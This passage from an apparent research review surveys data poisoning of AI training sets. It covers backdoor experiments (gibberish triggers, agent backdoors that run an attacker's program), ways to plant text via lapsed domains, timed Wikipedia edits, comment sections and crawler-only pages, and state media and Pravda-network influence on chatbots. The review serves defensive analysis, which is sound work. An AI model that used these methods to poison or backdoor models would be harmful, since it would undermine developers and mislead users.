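The gibberish attack also survived at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not clearly at 100,000 tokens. The attack by Souly and colleagues worked with 420,000 tokens, which is between these two amounts, so the results seem consistent, though the teams used different documents and measured the effect at different stages.

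The fourth attack may have failed because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly counteracts that backdoor. Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. Developers would not normally train a model to stop writing gibberish after a phrase they don't know about. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn a behavior as complex as answering harmful requests coherently.

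The hardest test so far is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026. The poisoned text was meant to make an agent with command-line access download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put the models through all three steps of post-training with clean data. They gave each agent 32 tries at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once.

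When the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 2%, 4% and 11%. Models trained without poisoned text never issued the command, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The team used far more poison than the 250-document experiment did. They also tried a much smaller dose on the largest model, using the rare string in 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. Twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%, which the paper attributes to noise, since the team ran each test once. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with slightly fewer than 500,000 tokens, before post-training. A harmful action that survives all of an agent's training therefore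 seems to need much more poison than gibberish does, although an attacker who gets many tries might still find a 1% success rate useful.

In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, size had the opposite effect. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift in preference after training on clean demonstrations, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the shift shrank from 19 points to 2.6. The effect in that model vanished when the poisoned text looked like ordinary prose rather than a labeled conversation. This is evidence against the idea that a government could change a chatbot's opinions by planting a modest amount of ordinary-looking text. Zhang and colleagues found lasting shifts in larger models, but their poison took the form of conversations between a user and an assistant.

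Other effects of pretraining text that need no trigger last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the pretraining data affected a model's tendency to misbehave, and that the effect persisted through post-training and through further training on Python code and multiple-choice questions. But the paper compares different mixes of pretraining data, so it does not show that a tiny amount of planted text would have the same effect.

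### Poison that never shows the planted behavior

In all the backdoor experiments on pretraining data described so far, the poisoned documents contained the behavior or stated it outright, so someone who knew what to look for could search for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) found a way to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in the training data. Each training example shifts the model's weights in some direction, and they used a computer search to find other text that shifts the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret prompt and response would. Their purpose was benign: they wanted dataset owners to be able to check whether someone had trained a model on their data.

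The experiments used models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned. Each model was tested for whether it had learned the secret by checking if each token of the response was among its 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token would be in the top 20 about 0.04% of the time. The probability of the largest model getting its result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

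That is overwhelming evidence that the poison changed the model, but weaker evidence that it changed what the model writes, because a model can rank the right token fifteenth every time and never write it. The method also required knowing the target's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. An ordinary quality filter rejected every poisoned sample because the text was mostly gibberish. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

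*Thought-Transfer* (2026) applies indirect poisoning to the examples of step-by-step reasoning that developers use in post-training. In a test on a model with 3 billion parameters, the team followed the poisoning with preference training on 10,000 math examples. The attack then succeeded less often but still worked more than half the time, and the model's useful reasoning also got worse.

### False medical claims

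Planted falsehoods can do harm without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open training corpus. The team replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

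This is closer to what a hostile state might want than gibberish is. But 0.001% of a whole corpus can be a much larger share of its text about a particular drug. The study's supplementary data show that, of the medical terms counted in The Pile, common terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure appear most often, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. The same number of false pages might therefore have more effect on a model's answers about an obscure drug than on its answers about a well-known disease. The result should not be taken as a general estimate of how much poisoned text it takes to change a model's answers, especially on a subject like the war in Ukraine, about which the web contains an enormous amount of text.

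### How far the results reach

The 250-document figure has become the best-known in this field, but it is easy to overinterpret. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the experiment planted only gibberish, in models much smaller than today's largest. The experiment does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Anthropic acknowledges much the same limits, noting that earlier work had found it harder to plant flaws in code or get around safety training.

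The experiments are much smaller than full-scale training runs. The 2026 pretraining experiments on backdoors and beliefs were smaller than the one from 2025, using models with at most 4 billion parameters. Training length is a less obvious problem. Souly and colleagues trained their larger models on 20 tokens per parameter, while the full training run of the original 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, used roughly 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter. Souly and colleagues doubled the usual data for their two smaller model sizes without weakening the attack, but they did not test anything close to a fifteenfold increase.

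Some evidence suggests that size will not protect the largest models from backdoors. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. The agent experiment also supports this conclusion. However, the shifts in preference that Graf and colleagues measured became less durable as models grew. These results are therefore more encouraging for a government that wants to sabotage a model than for one that wants to change its preferences.

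These experiments also assume that the attacker has access to the training data. Anthropic considers that access the main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one poisoned page could make the page longer.

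## Altering the web pages that crawlers collect

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could get poisoned material into a training set, one targeting image datasets and the other Wikipedia. Both exploit the delay between someone checking a page and someone else copying it.

### Buying lapsed domains

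Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing the pictures is expensive and copying them can raise copyright and privacy problems. Users then have to download the pictures from the original sites. If the holder of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can register it and put a different picture at the old address, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption.

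Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the pictures in each. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some of the domains had already expired.

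To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each and logged the requests, returning an error instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a malicious owner could have poisoned. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 pictures for each of 20 goals in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model mislabeled a chosen picture in six cases out of ten, and in nine out of ten it led a safety filter to flag a harmless picture as explicit.

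The team also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this. The only suspicious domain it found belonged to a speculator who replaced every picture with an advertisement.

This route matters less for language models. Common Crawl saves the page itself, so a domain's new owner cannot change the copy already in the archive. The new owner could change only what later crawls collect, and that text would have to pass the same filters as any other page.

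The weakness is only partly fixed. Six datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which show whether a picture has changed, and the team added an optional check to the most popular download tool. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Strict checking also throws out pictures that a site has merely resized or compressed. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

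### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers mostly train on complete copies of Wikipedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism on the site within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would probably never reach a training set. But if a false statement is online when the copying process reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently.

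In 2022, Wikipedia's snapshot process went through articles in a predictable order and at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach each article. Without making any edits themselves, they compared these predictions with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reversed changes, and estimated that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles.

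For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 were more exposed than English. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. No attacker would get close to these percentages in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles, and an attacker with a narrow aim would need far fewer.

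Carlini and colleagues recommended copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that editors could correct it. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch about 90% of vandalism. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but there is no public sign that it adopted either measure.

Other changes may have helped by accident. In January 2026 Wikimedia (2026) stopped publishing mid-month copies, which halves an attacker's opportunities. It also began replacing some old files with exports from a new system that it considers more stable. Nobody mentions poisoning in the public discussion of the decision. The timing measurements from 2022 may not apply to the new system, but the old system still produces the file of current articles that many users depend on.

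### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues looked for a way to add text to the other 99.9% and chose public comment sections, which let strangers add to pages they do not own. They took the idea from propaganda campaigns that use automated accounts to post the same message all over the web.

For such a comment, their three-stage formula gives:

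P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They replaced the existing comments in the saved pages with their own, without posting anything on real sites. The new comments were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total. The software that extracts plain text for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of these comments. Dolma 3's filters then removed most of the pages. The rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8%, the test for English passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so about 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

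The planted text had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but this made no significant difference.

Suppose an attacker wants poisoned comments in 250 documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor in earlier experiments. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post on only about 6,400 of them. Roughly 4,600 comments would survive extraction, and about 250 would survive the filters. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could easily handle this volume.

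That estimate is probably too favorable to the attacker. The 3.4% covers every page where the team detected comments, including those where a stranger could not post. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment systems had a form that anyone could use without an account. An attacker who used only those forms would have to try more than 800,000 pages, and moderators would delete some of the comments.

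The figure of 250 also comes from a different kind of poisoned text. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. If the effect depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to try more than 6 million pages. Nobody appears to have tested whether 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents. The survival rates are also for fluent English, and gibberish might survive less often.

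### From comments to a changed model

Graf and colleagues used text like these comments in experiments on company preferences. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 examples, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. Models trained on clean data preferred the favored company 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how much this rate increased over that of a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning on clean demonstrations.

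| Parameters | Before, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.1% poison | After, 0.001% poison | After, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In the two largest models, a hundred times as much poisoned data made almost no difference to the effect that remained after fine-tuning. With so few test questions, a shift of one to three points could be noise.

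The table covers text labeled as a conversation, which a developer could easily find and remove. In the largest model, text marked only with "Q" and "A" worked about as well. After fine-tuning, 2.2 points remained, compared with none for unlabeled prose.

It is hard to say how many comments an attacker would need to get even this far with a full-sized model. Poisoning 0.001% of a trillion-token corpus would take 10 million tokens, or about 200,000 surviving comments, so the attacker would have to try roughly 150 million pages. If the number of poisoned tokens matters rather than their share, the attacker could aim for the roughly half a million that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on at the lowest dose. That would take about 8 million pages, and the effect might still not survive fine-tuning.

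### Advertisements, rewriting and remedies

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertising, which anyone can do, does not work as a way to put text on the pages that crawlers collect. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, and none contained a text advertisement. 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most of the slots filled, but usually with content sealed off from the rest of the page. None of the little text they could extract came from an advertiser; it was either Google's own suggested links or stray code.

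Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which may also remove planted text. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poisoned text, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, repeated instructions in 1.0%, and a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers in 6.7%. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, since a faithful paraphrase preserves a false claim.

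Rewriting would therefore stop many backdoors but let most propaganda through. However, it often removes the question-and-answer form, which is useful to propagandists. Only 34.3% of the rewritten documents kept the claim in that form, and in the largest model the claim had a small lasting effect only when it was in that form.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could also treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, and compare successive copies of a page to spot text that users have recently added. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post and moderate more actively. WordPress publishing software runs 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could have a large effect. Removing all comments would be simpler but would discard many useful discussions.

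Vetting sites individually is less promising. According to *Organize the Web* (2025), a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl included 18,500 domains that supplied more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million that supplied fewer. A developer could review the first group by hand, but not the second.

Graf and colleagues acknowledge that company crawlers may behave differently from Common Crawl's, that some sites would have blocked their comments, and that they tested only one set of filters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the same deliberately false text through copies of three published filtering systems, and 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it survived. An estimate for Dolma 3 could therefore be far too high or too low for another corpus. Graf and colleagues expect less widely used languages to be more vulnerable, because an attacker can more easily flood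 a small body of text.

### Planted text already in circulation

The false text in that comparison came from a protest. Some opponents of AI run software that gives crawlers generated pages instead of real ones. Poison Fountain, for example, supplies text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can set their servers to pass to crawlers. Other tools, called "tarpits", waste a crawler's time with endless mazes of generated pages.

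Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents of this kind between January and June 2026, 14 of them from Poison Fountain and the rest from two tarpits. They also searched part of FineWeb, a corpus hosted by Hugging Face, and found one page from a tarpit. Common Crawl had captured 36 of that tarpit's pages in the crawls they searched, so the filters had removed nearly all of them. But in a test, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a published filter for code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, even though two thirds of its samples that the team checked by hand contained errors.

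This is direct evidence that text planted for machines can get from a web server into a published training corpus. The evidence is weaker for ordinary websites because all three sources belonged to people who had built the tools. The team trained no models, so the text's effect on models is unknown.

Some people plant instructions on web pages for AI systems that retrieve the pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 9,676 pages in Common Crawl with such instructions, either hidden or visible. Many of these pages had been online for a long time, and such pages were less common on the most popular sites. Once a crawler saves a page, its instructions can also enter training data.

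Hostile pages may also reach commercial models. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested four models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all four produced web addresses at the same 2,029 malicious domains. The paper attributes this overlap to the companies separately collecting data from the same parts of the web. The scammers were presumably trying to fool people, so this is contamination rather than poisoning. It still suggests that the companies' filters let through a good deal of unwanted material.

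### Powers that only governments have

Anyone with a small budget could try the methods described so far. Carlini and colleagues set aside two stronger methods: forcing a site's owner to change a page, and altering unencrypted traffic on its way to the reader. A government may be able to do both.

A government can give orders to the companies that host websites in its territory and to the registry that runs its national domain. It could choose a respected site with years of honest articles, without waiting for the domain to lapse. Encryption would not reveal the change of control, because it confirms only that a page comes from whoever controls the domain now. Carlini and colleagues easily obtained valid encryption certificates for the domains they had bought.

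No public case shows a government using these powers to influence a model. In the closest observed case, a government edited its own pages. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) reports that after a 2022 United Nations report used Chinese government websites as evidence of possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, the authorities took several of the sources offline and later reposted them without the sensitive parts. A crawler that arrived afterward would have collected the edited version. The authorities presumably wanted to keep information from foreign readers, and any effect on models would have been incidental.

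A government that altered a well-known private site could show the changed page only to crawlers, since readers might otherwise notice. The protest tools show that this technique is simple. A developer who thought to check could detect it fairly easily by fetching a sample of pages again from an ordinary home connection and comparing them with the crawled copies.

Governments have also changed web content in transit. In March 2015 a flood of traffic hit GreatFire.org, an organization that fights Chinese censorship, and then two pages that it ran on the code-hosting site GitHub. Marczak, Weaver and colleagues (2015), in *China's Great Cannon*, traced the flood to a Chinese system that they named the Great Cannon. It was separate from the country's censorship filter, the Great Firewall, but shared its location in the network. The Great Cannon intercepted some requests to servers of the Chinese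 search company Baidu and sent back malicious code that made visitors' browsers attack the targets. The Chinese government did not answer directly when asked whether it was involved, and Baidu denied that anyone had compromised its servers.

Most of the people whose browsers took part seem to have been outside mainland China. SecurityWeek reported that in a sample of about 13,000 IP addresses, nearly 6,000 were in Taiwan, more than 3,000 in Hong Kong and 800 in the United States. China is probably not the only country with this ability. *An Aggressive Turn in Chinese Censorship Practices* (Global Voices, 2015) reports that the researchers compared the system to QUANTUM, a tool of the US National Security Agency.

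In *China's Great Cannon*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) quoted the finding that matters most for training data, which is that the Great Cannon could replace any unencrypted content it intercepted. A foreign crawler requesting an unencrypted page from a Chinese server could therefore have received a false one. This is an inference, as nobody has reported it happening to a crawler. It would be harder to notice than the 2015 attack, which knocked websites offline. But far more of the web uses encryption now, and a system like the Great Cannon cannot rewrite an encrypted page without first defeating the encryption.

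Interference with traffic can also spread by accident. China blocks websites partly by giving false answers to the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. The Record reported that false answers for at least 77,000 sites had leaked into the records of companies outside China. ChinaFile's *V. The Locknet Leaks Out* explains that the same censorship can affect someone in Malaysia trying to reach a South Korean site if the traffic passes through China. A crawler in that position would most likely miss the page rather than collect a false one.

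Finally, a government can keep crawlers out. Brussee tried to reach all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries, and more than half were unavailable from abroad. About 10% deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Most of the other failures came from slow or fragmented networks. Russia has blocked foreign access to many government sites since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly to stop attacks that overload them. The United States blocks users in mainland China and Hong Kong from some government and military sites.

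Chinese officials have mainly worried that foreigners could piece together secrets from public documents. Brussee found no central plan behind the blocking, which varies by province and city, and the study did not examine its effect on training data. But selective blocking could shape a corpus without anyone publishing false information. If foreign crawlers can't reach a ministry's records but can reach the state news agency's English site, a model trained abroad will learn about the ministry mostly from the news agency.

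## State media and propaganda already in the data

A government can affect what models learn without tampering with other people's web pages, because it already publishes large amounts of news that anyone can copy for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace such text into models. It reports six studies, five on China and one comparing 37 countries.

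The team studied China because researchers can trace much of its government's role in the news. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both collections "state-coordinated media".

### Chinese state text in an open corpus

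The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. The team compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with the two collections by measuring their shared five-word sequences, and counted a match when the similarity reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source.

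About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was roughly the same for documents about soccer or the weather, but ranged from 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned various Chinese leaders and political institutions.

The team also reports 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts state-coordinated text copied to any site but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the team instead searched for text copied from Wikipedia, using a collection of similar size, state-coordinated text was still 12 times as common.

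Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded every such site would keep most of the matching documents. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart describes how official phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary text. Some matches may come from stock phrases that Chinese officials use all the time, rather than from any particular article.

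### From the corpus into models

Commercial developers might have filtered this text out, so the second study tested whether their models had learned it. The team picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words most distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave models the first half of each, and checked whether they produced the rest almost word for word. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the others, so the models were probably recalling them rather than guessing.

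This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data, but it doesn't establish where they came from. The percentages don't measure how much of the training data was state-coordinated, because the team chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorize. A model can also reproduce a slogan even if training on it didn't change the model's answers to other questions.

Only the third study provides direct causal evidence about training, because it altered a model's training data and measured the result. The team took Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles about similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third on other Chinese pages from CulturaX. The team then gave every version the same English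 instruction-following training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to Chinese-language questions about China that were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

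All three sets of documents made the model's answers more favorable, so some of the effect may come from training on any Chinese text. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news from the same controlled press. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese.

It is unclear how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The articles came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have the most influence, and were undiluted by other text in that stage. The same 6,400 articles scattered through trillions of tokens would presumably have much less effect. Graf and colleagues, whose slanted comments were a tiny share of the corpus, found that little of the effect remained after fine-tuning in their larger models.

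### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by asking the same questions in both languages. For GPT-3.5, the team translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants rated the answer to the Chinese version more favorable 75% of the time when the question was about China, and 53% of the time for other questions, which is about what guessing would produce.

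Using a language model as the judge, the team found the same pattern in four models, and it was stronger in the larger ones. The Chinese version was more favorable 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o, and 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, including 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the Chinese answers were again more favorable.

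These two audits show that asking in Chinese causes more favorable answers, but not why. Even without official direction, people who write in Chinese may be friendlier to China than people who write in English, and a developer's post-training may work differently in the two languages. For several models, asking in Chinese also produced more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, but not about Britain or the United States. This supports the state media explanation, since sympathetic official coverage of both governments might cause that pattern and patriotism wouldn't obviously do so.

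### Press freedom, and what other institutions do

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had on the Reporters Without Borders index, the more models tended to favor its government when asked in its own language rather than in English. The team also asked about China and the United States to check that models were not simply more positive about everything in those languages.

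By the time the paper appeared, companies had retired most of the models it tested. Messing, a co-author, reports that the team has since repeated the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. The newer models also completed far more of the memorized phrases, but also more ordinary web text, so this probably reflects their size rather than a growing share of state media.

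A correlation that strong is unlikely to be chance, but it could have other causes. Countries without a free press often also differ in wealth, in how much their people write online, and in how safe it is to criticize a leader on a personal blog. Some of those differences result from repression, which makes them very hard to separate from the effect of state media. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that none of the six studies could prove its claim by itself. It also offers no evidence that any government was trying to influence models, so for now this is contamination rather than poisoning.

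A broader objection, which Waight and colleagues raise themselves, is that every country's institutions shape the text in its language. Their study of what models say about the vaccine schedules of 59 countries suggests that public health agencies influence models in much the same way. Nobody would call it propaganda if a model asked in Norwegian repeated the Norwegian schedule. But in a country like China, the government also removes competing accounts, so the training data contains fewer alternatives to the official one.

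Independent media are making the imbalance worse by blocking crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, matched the FineWeb corpora against a database of state and public media. In English, these outlets supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages, but the share of those pages from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last big jump, in late 2024, came from a several-fold drop in pages from independent outlets.

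Since 2025, the database's "controlled" category has included the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, so the label does not mean that an outlet is hostile. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

The overall share also hides large imbalances on particular subjects. For a case study of the war in Ukraine, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, the Russian articles supplied at least 95% of the factual statements. The study did not count private newspapers, which also write about Crimea in English.

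### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a more likely case of deliberate poisoning. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder reported that one of these sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Yet Pulse Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reported that the network published up to 23,000 articles a day at one point, compared with about 6,000 in 2024.

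Publishing so much for so few readers suggests that the content is meant for software. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) thinks the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models, a tactic that researchers call "LLM grooming". But nobody has published an order or plan that shows this, and there are other possible motives. The sites could be meant for search engines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots' answers, points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

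The network became widely known in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the sites had spread. According to Riddle, 34% of the 450 answers relayed the false story, 18% declined to answer and 48% debunked it. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues got much lower numbers a month later. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each, from both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both. Most of the other answers that cited a Pravda site challenged the claim in some way, though about a third of them presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

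The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, did not publish the full set, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as false. Of the researchers' own 13 questions, five came from NewsGuard's report, five matched claims found only on Pravda sites, and three concerned stories that major news outlets had debunked. All 34 citations appeared in answers to the first ten. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when there is a "data void", meaning hardly any reliable source has covered the subject.

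The study presents data voids as an alternative to grooming, but the two are compatible. A propagandist who wanted chatbots to repeat a claim would do best to invent one that no newspaper had covered, and the results would look the same. The study does show that the network had little effect on well-covered subjects, though it was small and used only English questions.

### Why a citation does not reveal the training data

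A chatbot's citation refers to a page the chatbot retrieved while composing the answer. The citation would look the same if the page had gone online an hour earlier, years after the model's pretraining.

NewsGuard worded its claim fairly carefully, writing of "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots in a passage quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Meduza's headline referred to training data instead, as did many later accounts.

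The results from Manchester and Bern also suggest that retrieval, rather than training, produced the links to Pravda. Nearly all of them came from Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on models from OpenAI, while ChatGPT produced few or none. If training had made OpenAI's models favor Pravda, ChatGPT should have favored it too. A difference in how the two products search the web is a simpler explanation.

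To find out what a model learned, a researcher can turn off its web search, or give a base model (one that has not been through post-training) the start of an article and see whether it completes the rest. A failure proves little, because models memorize only a small part of their training data.

Most audits from 2026 left the search function on, so they too are mainly about retrieval:

- Demos, a British think tank, analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda organization that the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.
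- Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to Russian state outlets that the European Union has banned, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).
- The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), both models repeated a false or contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Among those answers, Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% and Claude in 28%.

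The difference between the 70% and the earlier 5% does not show that chatbots have become worse, because GDI chose only subjects with almost no reliable coverage. For example, GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye in the summer of 2026, and the answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence. The claim was only weeks old, so the models must have found it on the web. Subject and wording also affect which sources chatbots cite in ordinary use. ISD found that questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of Russian state sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees, and that ChatGPT cited more of these sources when the question was biased.

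Blocking known propaganda sites is easier in retrieval than in training, but it may not help much. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites with Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34). This may be because propaganda narratives also appear on mainstream sites. In *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of 2,183 search results in nine languages, many of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives were on such sites, so a blocklist missed most of them.

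### What has reached the archives

Retrieval explains what the chatbots did in these tests, but the same articles may still end up in training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

That is a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages. If filters kept these pages at the overall rate for Olmo 3, about one in eighty, some 500 would remain. The true number could be lower, since the network copies most of its text from elsewhere and developers remove duplicates. Propaganda can also enter indirectly through Wikipedia, which nearly every developer trains on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites as sources.

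DFRLab then tried to find out whether a model had learned any propaganda, by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of known articles. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not cover them. Older material gave mixed results:

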